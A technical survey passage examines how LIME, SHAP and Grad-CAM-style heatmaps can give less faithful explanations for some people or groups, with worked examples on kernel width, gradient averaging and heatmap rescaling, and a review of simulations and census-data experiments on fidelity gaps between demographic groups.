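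$$e^{-\|z\|^2/2}\cdot e^{-\|z-x\|^2/2w^2}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\left\|z-\dfrac{x}{1+w^2}\right\|^2}{2w^2/(1+w^2)}\right)$$

The weighted samples therefore centre on x/(1+w²). Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derive the same centre for any mean and standard deviation. With ten features the default width w is 0.75√10, or 2.37, so w² is 5.625 and the centre is about 0.15x, which is 15 per cent of the way from the population average to the person. The weighted samples have a standard deviation of 0.92 on each feature, compared with 1 before weighting, so the kernel barely narrows them.

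For a person at distance 3 from the average, the surrogate's samples are centred 2.5 units away from that person, and at distance 6 they are centred 5.1 units away. Distance 3 is close to the typical distance with ten such features, which is √10, or about 3.2. If the features are independent and normal, only about one person in 12,000 is further out than distance 6, but correlated features and long tails make such distances more common.

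The mismatch causes an error only if the model behaves differently in the two places. With normally distributed samples, the surrogate's coefficient for a feature is the model's average slope over the weighted samples. If the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so the coefficient is right for everyone. If the slope changes at a steady rate as the feature increases, the error is that rate times 0.85 times the person's distance from the feature's mean.

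In the debt example, the model's slope is −0.20 for the applicant whose debt is three standard deviations above the mean. If this applicant is average on the other nine features, LIME's coefficient is about −0.009, less than a twentieth of the true slope. For an applicant with average debt, the true slope is 0 and LIME's coefficient is −0.003. With the same settings, LIME is therefore accurate for a typical applicant but greatly understates the effect of debt for someone deep in debt. It might leave debt out of that person's explanation altogether, because the package selects features using the same weighted samples.

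Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how well the surrogate fits its own samples, but those samples lie mostly near the average, so a surrogate can fit them well and still be wrong about the person. The fit may also be poor. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people in US census data, using 12 features without binning. The surrogates accounted for a median of 54.5 per cent of the weighted variation in the model's scores, and for less than half in a fifth of the explanations. With the default bins, the median was about 62 per cent.

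A better check is to compare the surrogate's score for the person, which the package also returns, with the model's own score. In the debt example, the surrogate deducts about 0.03 from the applicant's score and the model deducts 0.20, so an auditor who compared the scores would notice the error.

### Why a narrower kernel is not enough

A narrower kernel would make only nearby samples count, but LIME draws few samples near a person who is far from the average. The effective sample size, (Σπ)²/Σπ², measures this shortage as the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average of the same precision. The table shows approximate values for the ten-feature example with 5,000 samples, excluding the person's own record, which the package adds with full weight.

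| Kernel width | Centre of weighted samples | Mismatch at distance 3 | Mismatch at distance 6 | Effective samples at distance 3 | Effective samples at distance 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 0.15x | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3,700 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0.5x | 1.5 | 3.0 | 265 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8x | 0.6 | 1.2 | about 1 | about 1 |

The surrogate has eleven coefficients to estimate, including the intercept. At a width of 1, the person at distance 3 has enough effective samples for this, but the person at distance 6 does not. That person's coefficients would depend mostly on which few samples happened to land nearby. The weights of these samples are also so small that the ridge penalty would shrink the coefficients almost to zero. Narrowing the kernel thus replaces one kind of error with another, and people far from the average get worse explanations either way.

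Some random variation remains even at the default width. When Patel reran LIME on the same people with new random samples, age's share of the total attribution typically changed by 0.4 percentage points. This was five times as much as for SHAP, although the study didn't give the two methods equal computing budgets.

Garreau and von Luxburg found that the kernel width can also change an explanation, however many samples LIME draws. In *Explaining the Explainer* they analysed a version of LIME that fits the surrogate to binned features but weights samples by their actual distance from the case. One of their models was 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which the two features matter equally. At a width of 1, the coefficients for one case were 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, only the first feature remained in the explanation. They also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the case generally has an error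 that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of samples grows.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyses the package's default weights, which depend only on how many bins match. As the kernel width approaches zero, so do all the coefficients. At intermediate widths a coefficient can change sign, which happened when Garreau and von Luxburg explained a non-linear model trained on wine data. They advise using a large width to avoid both problems, and consider the default width satisfactory.

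But a large width makes the explanation much less local. With the package's default width, a sample that differs from the person on every feature still has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, compared with 1 for a sample that matches on every feature. This holds for any number of features, because the default width grows with the square root of that number. Garreau and von Luxburg show that a wide enough kernel has nearly the same effect as giving every sample the same weight. The coefficient for debt is then the model's average score for artificial people in the applicant's debt bin, minus its average score for those in the other bins.

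LIME's coefficient, as an average over all the samples, is a reasonable summary of how the model treats large debts in general. If the model is linear, the coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient and doesn't depend on the kernel width. If the model ignores a feature, LIME gives it zero apart from sampling noise, as marginal SHAP does. But people read a LIME explanation as an account of one person's score, and the average explains that score poorly if the person is unusual.

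The choice of bins can also remove an important feature from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model's prediction for a case near the middle of the data. The model had ten evenly distributed features. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins per feature, but nearly all disappeared with five. This happened because the case then fell into the central bin on each feature, and the bins on either side balanced out.

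### What counts as local

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argued in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* that the problem lies in the sampling and that tuning the kernel can't fully solve it. LIME draws its samples from the entire dataset, so features that matter everywhere can hide features that matter only near the person. They illustrated this with a random forest that separated two interlocking crescents of points. The border between the two classes curves, so its direction varies. LIME drew similar lines for three points in quite different places, following the border's overall direction rather than its direction near each point.

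They scored how well the surrogate matched the model's decisions within a small sphere around each person. On the crescents, the average score was 0.89 with the default kernel and 0.96 with a narrower one. Narrowing the kernel helped much less on four real datasets, even with the best width for each. The score rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on credit data and from 0.64 to 0.67 on news data, hardly changed on cancer data, and fell from 0.85 to 0.83 on tennis data. Sampling around the nearest point where the model's decision changes scored higher on all five datasets.

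These averages cover all the cases and don't compare demographic groups. However, the scores on the credit data had a standard deviation of 0.21 with the default kernel, so some applicants got much more faithful explanations than others. In the crescents, LIME did worst where the local border differed most from the overall one. If members of a group were concentrated in such places, their explanations would be less faithful on average.

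There is no agreed definition of "local" to replace LIME's. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) compares several methods that search for the model's decision boundary. One uses the nearest point on the boundary, which is a clear definition but may capture too little if the boundary bends. Another explores more of the boundary but does not clearly define how far "local" extends. Two methods can therefore give different explanations for the same person even if neither has miscalculated, so a fidelity gap between groups may depend on the size of the neighbourhood in which an auditor measures it.

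### Three meanings of distribution shift

Discussions of LIME's errors often mention distribution shift, but the term covers several different comparisons.

LIME's artificial samples differ from real data. Like marginal SHAP, LIME creates implausible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. This difference is present in every explanation, even if there is only one demographic group and nothing changes after training. Rahnama and Boström (2019) measured it for text and images, but not for tabular data, in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*.

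The people on whom a model is used can also differ from those in its training data. If a bank trains a model in a rich region and then lends in a poor one, the new applicants will have lower incomes than the people in the training data, which is an example of covariate shift. LIME usually takes its means and bins from the training data, so the new applicants lie further from the centre of its samples. The model may also predict repayment badly for them, but that is a separate problem from the fidelity of the explanations.

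The third comparison is between demographic groups, which may differ in average income, as in the examples above (covariate shift), or in how the outcome depends on income (concept shift). *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions, and in its simulations both shifts widened the fidelity gap more than unequal group sizes did.

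Concept shift can cause a large error even for people who are average on every numeric feature. Suppose a model with ten features adds 0.10 to the score for each standard deviation of working hours for majority members, but only 0.02 for minority members. With the numeric bins off, LIME still draws group membership at random, so 90 per cent of its samples are majority members. A sample loses only 8.5 per cent of its weight for being from a different group than the person being explained. The surrogate has a single coefficient for hours, which is about 0.09 in everyone's explanation. This is too low by 0.01 for the majority and too high by 0.07 for the minority. With equal group sizes, the error would be about 0.04 for each group.

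The error arises only if the model has learned the difference between the groups. A linear model that never sees group membership uses the same slope for everyone, so LIME reproduces that slope correctly for both groups. Such a model may predict the minority's outcomes badly even though its explanations are accurate.

### When a minority gets worse explanations

LIME's defaults put a minority at a disadvantage if its members lie further from the pooled mean, or if the model's slopes change more in the region where they are. The first condition is more likely for a minority because the pooled mean lies closer to the larger group.

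For example, suppose two groups' averages differ by one standard deviation on each of ten features, and people vary equally around their own group's average. If the minority makes up 10 per cent of the data, its average is 0.9 standard deviations from the pooled mean on each feature, and the majority's is 0.1 away. The typical distance from the pooled mean is then 4.1 units for a minority member and 3.0 for a majority member. With binning turned off, the surrogate centres on a point about 3.5 units from the minority member being explained, compared with 2.6 for the majority member. If the groups were equally large, the typical distance from the pooled mean would be 3.2 in both.

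This disadvantage disappears if the model is linear, because distance then causes no error. It can reverse if both groups have the same averages but members of the minority vary less, because they then lie closer to the mean and LIME will tend to explain their scores better. The direction of the difference also matters. In the debt example, a minority with unusually small debts would be far from the average, but LIME's coefficient would be close to the model's slope there, which is zero. The applicants with bad explanations would be those with very large debts, most of whom could belong to the majority.

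## Theory: Grad-CAM and regions of high activation

Unlike SHAP and LIME, Grad-CAM runs the model only on the real input, so it avoids the errors that come from unrealistic records or distant samples. Its errors come from how it combines the network's internal values. It gives each activation map a single weight for the whole image, so a heatmap can highlight places where the network responds strongly even if they did not raise the score. This high-activation bias could affect groups differently if the network responds more strongly to some people's images than to others'. However, the single weight causes no error in several of the most widely used networks, though Grad-CAM has other problems there.

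### From gradients to a heatmap

Write A^k_ij for the value of activation map k in cell (i, j) of the grid, and s for the network's pneumonia score before conversion to a probability. The gradient ∂s/∂A^k_ij is the rate at which the score changes with that one value. If it is 3, raising the activation by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.3. The average gradient over all Z cells of the map is the map's weight α_k, and L_ij is the heat in cell (i, j):

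$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Software then rescales the values so that the hottest place gets 1.

### What the averaging loses

Suppose a network has only one activation map, with two locations. The network responds strongly to the first location, but that response lowers the score.

| | First place | Second place |
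|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 2 |
| Gradient | −1 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM: activation × average gradient (1) | 10 | 2 |
| HiResCAM: activation × its own gradient | −10 | 6 |

Grad-CAM marks the first place. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposes HiResCAM to fix this flaw. HiResCAM skips averaging the gradients and marks the second place. If the score is the sum of activations times gradients, HiResCAM is right, because setting the first activation to zero would raise the score by 10, and setting the second to zero would lower it by 6.

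With a single map and a positive average gradient, Grad-CAM ranks places by activation alone. With many maps, its error at a place is (average gradient − local gradient) × activation, summed over the maps. In the example, this is 2 × 10 = 20 for the first place and −2 × 2 = −4 for the second. A gradient mismatch of the same size therefore produces a larger error where the activation is higher.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer turns the last activation maps into the score. Such a layer has a separate weight for every cell of every map:

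$$s=b+\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient for each cell is its weight, so the inner sum is the HiResCAM value for that place. These values, over all places, add up to the score minus the constant b. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their average, so its values need not correspond to any part of the score's calculation.

The proof doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers. In those networks, a strong activation's effect on the score may have levelled off, so its gradient is zero. HiResCAM then gives that location no heat, even if removing the activation would sharply lower the score. Draelos and Carin say that neither method has a guarantee for these networks.

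Online workers also compared pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for everyday photographs, made with variants of two standard networks and covering 250 combinations of image and object. For most of the 20 kinds of object, they more often judged Grad-CAM's marked area to be larger. When the object was a person, 52 per cent of judgements picked Grad-CAM's area as larger and 36 per cent picked HiResCAM's. For potted plants, the figures were 22 and 68 per cent, so Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't always spread the heat. In two chest CT examples, Grad-CAM put the heat for a lung abnormality on the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM put it on the lungs. Two examples don't show how often this happens.

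A more direct test is to hide part of the image from the network. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, did this with a network similar to VGG16, an older design with three fully connected layers. They permanently cut the connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last activation maps, so the lowest 24 per cent of the image could not affect the network's output. The trained network still included the right label in its top five predictions for 87.0 per cent of test photographs, compared with 90.4 per cent for an uncut version.

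Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made 100 composite pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. A faithful heatmap would have no heat in the invisible part. They measured the heat there as a percentage of the heat in the whole picture, using the square root of the summed squares for both. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 per cent, which is well above zero but less than the 49 per cent that a completely uniform heatmap would get. The invisible cells had gradients of zero, but Grad-CAM still gave them each map's average weight.

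### Networks that end in global average pooling

The original version of the method, CAM, avoided this problem by working only with a certain kind of network. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced it for networks that end in two simple steps. The first, global average pooling, reduces each activation map to its average. The second is one linear layer, which multiplies each average by a weight w_k and adds up the results:

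$$s=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w_k}{Z}$$

The gradient is the same in every cell of a map, so averaging does not change it. The example's gradients of −1 and 3 could not occur within one map. If both gradients are 1, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give 10 and 2, which are the true contributions to the score.

Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heatmaps for the last convolutional layer of networks that end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. To compare the methods on ResNet and DenseNet, they had to build variants without the pooling.

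This greatly limits how much the averaging error can explain differences between groups. If a hospital uses a standard DenseNet and takes heatmaps from its last layer, the averaging can't make women's heatmaps worse than men's, however much their activations differ.

The result covers only the maps that the network pools. In earlier layers the gradient can vary from place to place, and the error returns. pytorch_grad_cam's *Introduction*, the guide to a popular software package, correctly suggests the last block for ResNet. But it also lets users average the heatmaps of several layers, and suggests layers for vision transformers, a newer type of image model that the proofs don't cover.

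### What remains in every network

The coarse grid limits even an exact heatmap. On an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each of the 14 by 14 cells is 2.5 centimetres across, which is larger than many lesions. Each cell also responds to a much wider area than it covers, because every convolutional layer combines neighbouring values. Taimeskhanov and colleagues demonstrate this with HiResCAM on a network that had no access to 24 per cent of each picture. HiResCAM put no heat in that part, but it left the bottom 61 per cent of the picture blank, including 37 per cent that could still influence the score through cells higher up. Some of the activation in a red cell over the lung could similarly come from a metal marker beside it.

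Grad-CAM heatmaps also leave out negative evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that regions with negative totals probably belong to other objects in the picture, and they found that keeping these totals made the heatmaps worse at locating objects. But in medicine, evidence against a diagnosis can matter as much as evidence for it.

Suppose a network has wrongly learned to treat the shadow of breast tissue as evidence against pneumonia. A lesion adds 6 to a man's pneumonia score. An identical lesion adds 6 to a woman's score, but the shadow subtracts 5, so her score is 1 and his is 6. Grad-CAM drops the negative value, so both heatmaps show only the lesion, and an auditor who compares them will see no sign that the network treated the two patients differently. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight whatever lowers the score,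 which would reveal the shadow.

Negative evidence can also fall on the object itself. In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim found that when networks end in global average pooling, maps with negative weights overlap the labelled object about as much as maps with positive weights. For example, a map that responds to cats' bodies may also respond to a dog's body, and count against the label "dog". The positive and negative contributions then partly cancel out, so the dog's body looks unimportant.

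Heat also shows the contribution of each cell, not of a whole region. In a bird photograph that Bae and colleagues analysed, one feature map responded to the head and another to the body. Each added about 0.10 to the score. The head is smaller, so its feature map had a lower average (2.5 against 9.9), and the network had learned a larger weight for it (0.04 against 0.01). The hottest point of the head was therefore more than four times as hot as that of the body. The heatmap is accurate for each cell, but a reader would probably conclude that the network had hardly used the body. Similarly, a haze across the whole lung can look less important on a heatmap than a compact lesion that adds the same amount to the score.

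### Rescaling each image to its own maximum

The strongest value in a heatmap varies greatly from image to image. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), a paper on using heatmaps to locate objects, gives this as the reason researchers usually rescale each heatmap separately. Rescaling makes every heatmap readable, but it removes the information about how strong the evidence was. For example, after rescaling, a heatmap with values of 10 and 3 looks the same as one with values of 1 and 0.3.

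If software marks every place with at least half the maximum heat, the marked area can also change while the background's contribution stays the same.

| | Lesion | Background | Half the maximum | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response to the lesion | 10 | 3 | 5 | lesion only |
| Weak response to the lesion | 4 | 3 | 2 | lesion and background |

The background has a value of 3 in both images. It is marked in the second only because the lesion has a lower value there, so lower contrast enlarges the highlighted area. The network responded less to the lesion, but a reader might think it responded more to the background. A continuous colour scale makes the effect less abrupt, but the background still rises from 30 to 75 per cent of full colour.

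The size of the effect depends on the threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around objects using a threshold of 15 per cent of the maximum. The background would be marked in both images at that level, and in neither at 80 per cent. The difference in this example appears only at thresholds between 30 and 75 per cent.

The result also depends on whether the software subtracts the minimum before dividing by the maximum. If the image contained only the lesion and the background, subtracting the minimum would turn both pairs into 1 and 0 and remove the difference between them. But if any cell has zero heat, which is common once Grad-CAM has dropped negative values, both methods give the same result. MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, drops the negatives and then subtracts the minimum by default, so the example usually applies to its heatmaps too.

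Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how the choice of rescaling method affects object localization, using CAM-type heatmaps that kept their negative values. In some heatmaps, subtracting the minimum meant that one very low value raised all the others, and nearly the whole picture was marked. For one method of training networks to recognise birds, dividing by the maximum gave an average localization score of 65.4, compared with 60.6 when the minimum was subtracted first. Both scores came from the same networks, using the best threshold for each procedure.

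A very strong response elsewhere in the image can remove a region from the marked area. If a pacemaker contributes 30 to the score and a lesion contributes 10, the lesion falls below half the maximum and is not marked. Bae and colleagues show two photographs in which the same rule marked 23 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other, because the first had a small region of extremely high values.

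In a network with global average pooling, the heatmap still shows relative contributions correctly. The background supplies 3 of the 13 points of positive evidence in the first image and 3 of the 7 in the second. The rescaled presentation is misleading because it hides the fall in the lesion's contribution from 10 to 4, but an auditor can see this fall in the values before rescaling.

### Is strong activation a sign of importance?

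In a network with pooling, a strong activation makes a large contribution if the map's weight is large. In other networks, neither the activation nor the weight reliably indicates the contribution. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) criticised the weights. It took three activation maps for a photograph of an animal and used each as a mask, so that the network received only the region where that map was active. The map of the head had the highest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, but its region raised the score least. Wang and colleagues call this "false confidence" and suggest that averaged gradients and gradients close to zero may cause it.

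The example is less conclusive than it looks, because a map's contribution depends on its activations as well as its weight. In the bird photograph, one map had four times the weight of the other, yet both contributed equally, with no error in the gradients. Masking also makes the picture unnatural, which may affect the network's score in other ways.

Score-CAM, an alternative from Wang and colleagues, weights each map by the network's score for the image masked with that map. They tested it on 2,000 photographs, keeping only the half of each picture that a heatmap marked as important. The score fell by an average of 31.5 per cent with Score-CAM and 47.8 per cent with Grad-CAM. This test somewhat favours Score-CAM because it also uses masking to choose its weights.

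Score-CAM still applies one weight to a whole map, so better weights don't remove the high-activation bias. In the experiment with the invisible region, Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured 19.9 per cent for Score-CAM, only slightly less than the 22.7 per cent for Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM, which extracts the main pattern in the activations and ignores the score, reached 51.7 per cent, about what a uniform heatmap would get. Grad-CAM's gradients therefore add information about what the network uses, even in a network where they cause errors.

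Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar mixture of signal and error when they covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the changes in score with Grad-CAM's heat. The rank correlation was 0.254, which was higher than for the older methods they tried but still weak. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a related problem in five other attribution methods, which highlighted conspicuous watermarks whether or not the watermarks were informative.

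Clinicians can't easily detect the bias by looking at heatmaps. Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, asked two dermatologists to compare heatmaps with the asymmetry, borders and colours of 100 melanomas. Grad-CAM agreed at least partly with their assessments in 93.6 per cent of cases. Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use the melanoma score, did so in 86.4 per cent. Strong activations often fall on the lesion regardless of that score.

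### How activation could differ between groups

These problems affect groups differently only if something about a group changes the activations or the gradients. According to the formulas, a weaker response to the lesion then spreads the marked area, and in networks without pooling, a stronger response increases the averaging error. The earlier links, from a group's characteristics to the activations or gradients, are less certain. In the table, "untested" means that none of the heatmap studies described above measured the link.

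| Possible cause | Effect on the image or on training | Effect on activation strength |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | Plausible: a dark lesion may stand out less on dark skin | Untested |
| Body size | Plausible: thicker tissue scatters more X-rays and lowers contrast | Untested |
| Image quality | Plausible: groups may go to hospitals with different equipment | Plausible: blur weakens edges, to which many learned features respond |
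| Scarce training examples | Shown in one case: the network learned a gender stereotype | Untested |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simple untrained network that can't see the lower half of the image, Grad-CAM's expected heat at any place has a lower bound proportional to the intensity of the pixels there. Halving the brightness of every pixel in such a network would also halve every activation, but rescaling cancels the change, so a uniformly darker image wouldn't produce a weaker final heatmap. Only a change in the contrast between places would alter it.

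Software usually standardises pixels before they reach a trained network. With the values Wang and colleagues used for the red channel, black becomes −2.1, white 2.2 and a medium tone 0. A dark patch can therefore be as far from zero as a bright one. The effect of skin tone on activations could go in either direction, depending on what the network has learned.

Image preparation may also matter. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues used a system that first cut out the lesion and removed most of the surrounding skin, so contrast with that skin would have had less influence on the heatmap. They don't report results by skin tone.

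Body size could plausibly have a second effect through the coarse grid. If X-rays of children and adults both cover 35 centimetres, a child's lungs fill fewer cells, and each cell covers a larger share of the child's anatomy. Cropping each image to the chest would remove most of this difference.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search. Men appeared in 78 per cent of the doctor pictures, and women in 93 per cent of the nurse pictures. The network misclassified several female doctors as nurses, and Grad-CAM's heatmaps suggested that it was using faces and hairstyles to classify people. When the researchers included more female doctors and male nurses in a training set of the same size, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The improvement supports what the heatmaps suggested, even though this network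 had no global average pooling.

The experiment shows that a shortage of examples can change what a network uses, but it doesn't show that a shortage weakens activations. If a network has seen few lesions on dark skin, its activation for them might be 4 instead of 10, and the marked area would spread. With global average pooling, the wider heatmap would then accurately reflect that the network recognises lesions less well in that group. Wider heatmaps for one group are therefore not enough to establish whether the explanation method or the network is the cause.

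## Controlled experiments where the cause is known

The way SHAP and LIME are calculated implies that their explanations will be worse for a group whose features or outcomes follow a different pattern from everyone else's, provided the model has learned the difference. This is hard to confirm with real records because real groups differ in many ways at once. Researchers who generate their own data can change one thing, keep the rest the same, and see whether the explanations get worse. The most complete experiment of this kind tested LIME. Experiments on SHAP and image methods have so far tested only parts of the argument.

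### Four changes to a simulated population

Mhasawade and colleagues simulated 20,000 people, half in a disadvantaged group (A = 0) and half in an advantaged one (A = 1). Each person also has two features:

$$C\sim N(0,1),\qquad L=0.7A+0.3C+\text{noise}$$

C is unrelated to group, while L is on average 0.7 higher in the advantaged group. The chance of a positive outcome is 0.1 if 0.5C − 1.5L + 0.5 is low and 0.9 if it is high. Two people with the same C and L therefore have the same chance regardless of group, so a good model doesn't need to know the group.

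The researchers trained a linear model (logistic regression) and a neural network on 70 per cent of the people, both with and without group membership as an input. They ran LIME on the remaining people, with binning turned off and 1,000 artificial samples per explanation, and counted how often LIME's surrogate gave the same decision as the model. They repeated this with five random seeds. The table shows the difference in agreement between the two groups, in percentage points.

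| What changed | Model | Group membership left out | Group membership included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged share of training data, from 5% to 50% | linear | 0.23 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| | neural | 0.19 → 0.19 | 1.6 → 1.1 |
| Overlap between training and test data, from 100% to 20% | linear | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 2.2 |
| | neural | 0.18 → 0.84 | 0.18 → 4.46 |
| Concept shift, from moderate to strong | linear | 0.09 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.55 |
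| | neural | 3.70 → 27.63 | 1.47 → 5.92 |

(In their text, Mhasawade and colleagues print the starting values 0.52 and 1.6 the other way round. They also write that both gaps fell, which is only possible in the order shown here.)

Group size alone made no difference to the network without group membership. Its gap stayed at 0.19 points, or about six of the 3,000 people tested in each group, and even that may be chance. The gap is measured as an absolute difference, so random errors can't average out to zero. If LIME matched the model for 99 per cent of people in both groups, a test of this size would still show an average gap of about 0.2 points.

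This is limited evidence against the idea that a minority gets worse explanations simply because it is small. The models had only two or three inputs, so few people were very far from the centre of LIME's samples. Counting decisions also misses coefficient errors that don't change the decision, such as the understated effect of debt in the earlier LIME example.

Group size mattered a little more when the models had data on group membership. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that these models learned a false link between group and outcome, which happens more easily when one group has few examples.

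To create covariate shift, the researchers removed disadvantaged people with low values of L from the training data but kept them in the test data. A model that wasn't given group membership could still learn what a low L means from advantaged people, since the rule is the same for everyone. A model that was given group membership could treat the disadvantaged group separately, but it had no examples of disadvantaged people with a low L. The network's gap then rose to 4.46 points.

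### Why concept shift had the largest effect

For the concept-shift test, the researchers gave the two groups different rules. The chance of a positive outcome is 0.9 if the group's expression is at least zero, and 0.1 otherwise:

$$\text{advantaged: } 0.5C+0.5L-0.2\qquad\qquad \text{disadvantaged: } 0.5C+(\beta-1)L-0.2$$

Mhasawade and colleagues call β = 1.5 a low shift, but it makes the two rules identical. Their moderate shift (β = 0.5) gives L a coefficient of −0.5 in the disadvantaged group, and their strong shift (β = −0.5) gives it −1.5. In both cases, a higher L helps one group and hurts the other. The 27.63-point gap therefore comes from reversing a feature's effect, which is a much greater difference than, for example, income mattering somewhat less in one group.

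That gap is for the network that isn't given group membership. The network can probably infer the group from L and C, which would let it apply a different rule to each group. The researchers also reduced the noise in L for this test, and L − 0.3C equals 0.7A plus that noise. The groups are seven standard deviations apart on L − 0.3C if the stated 0.1 is the noise's standard deviation, and about two apart if it is the variance.

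A network can learn such a combination and then apply the right rule to each group, but LIME's surrogate has only one coefficient for L and one for C. LIME also draws L and C separately, so many of its samples have combinations that belong to neither group. When group membership is an input, the surrogate can at least include a separate term for it, which may be why the gap was only 5.92 points. This account fits the formulas, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers give a more general explanation, that leaving out group membership may hide its importance in the network's predictions.

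The linear model without group membership had a fidelity gap of only 0.04 points under strong concept shift, as the theory predicts for a model that can't apply a different rule to each group. But the difference in its predictive accuracy between the groups grew as the shift became stronger, and an auditor who checked only the fidelity gap would have missed this.

In the last test, the researchers removed C from the models' inputs. When they increased C's direct effect on the outcome from 0.5 to 1.5, the gap for the network without C rose from 0.27 to 1.55 points. The network that kept C had gaps of 0.13 and 0.09, and the linear models' gaps never exceeded 0.07 in these comparisons.

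All four tests retrain the model whenever the data change. A wider gap could therefore arise because the retrained model has a shape that is harder to imitate, or because the new data changed the means and standard deviations that LIME uses to draw its samples. The experiment shows which change in the data caused the gap, but not which of these two reasons explains it. The agreement gap also does not show which group had the worse explanations.

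### The same tests on census records

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the tests on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records of 48,842 people. The models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers treat men as the disadvantaged group because the models predicted men's incomes less accurately than women's, not because of pay or social position. The network with gender as an input was right for 78.1 per cent of men and 91.1 per cent of women.

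The effect of working hours on income differed between men and women in these records, at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. In the simulation, the researchers had varied the strength of the concept shift. They could not do that here, so they compared models with and without gender. They also compared models with and without nationality to study an omitted variable.

| Input | Model | Gap with the input | Gap without it |
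|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | linear | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| | neural | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Nationality | linear | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| | neural | 8.3 | 7.0 |

In the census data, leaving out either feature narrowed the gap slightly. In the simulation, leaving out group membership under strong concept shift had made the network's gap almost five times as large, and leaving out C had also widened it. Mhasawade and colleagues call the census findings consistent with the simulation in their abstract, but acknowledge in their results that these comparisons went the opposite way.

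The paper's text gives smaller figures for the same comparisons, such as 2.1 points for the linear model with gender. According to its tables, these are gaps from the average, not gaps between the groups. Dividing the gap from the average by the gap between the groups gives the better-served group's share of the data. The result here is about a third, and women make up about a third of the dataset, so LIME was less faithful for men, the majority.

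One likely reason is that few women in these records earn more than $50,000. The model and the surrogate can agree about most women just by both predicting a low income. More decisions about men fall near the decision boundary, where the model and the surrogate can disagree.

The other two tests gave mixed results. When the researchers raised the share of men in the training data from 5 to 50 per cent, the gap from average fell from 3.77 to 1.40 points for one linear model and from 2.11 to 1.13 for the other. The networks' gaps fell by less than a point. To create covariate shift, the researchers removed men with long working hours from the training data. Restoring the full range of hours reduced the gap from 4.61 to 2.94 points for the network without gender, which is consistent with the simulation, but increased it from 0.50 to 2.93 points for the network with gender.

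### The missing experiment on SHAP

No published simulation appears to have given demographic groups different feature correlations and then measured SHAP's error for each group. The earlier example of a pooled correlation was only a calculation for a two-feature linear model. Popoola and Sheppard write that minority groups in sparse regions of the data are especially prone to extrapolation errors and unstable LIME attributions. Their claim agrees with the theory, but experiments are needed to show how much this matters for typical models.

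Several simulations come close to a controlled comparison of demographic groups. Aas and colleagues tested linear and non-linear models at various strengths of dependence between features, but within a single population. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes a larger design with 50 features in ten correlated clusters, using 50 fresh datasets at each level of within-cluster correlation from 0 to 0.95. However, the "groups" in that paper are groups of features rather than people.

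That design also shows why it is hard to agree on how to run the missing experiment. Measuring an explanation's error requires a correct answer to compare it with. In this simulation, the correct answer gives all five features in a cluster equal credit, because the outcome depends on their average. But the paper acknowledges that a model may rely on just one feature of a correlated pair, and that an explanation crediting only that feature would then be legitimate. Researchers would face the same choice of standard in an experiment with demographic groups, and a different choice could reverse which group seems to have the worse explanations.

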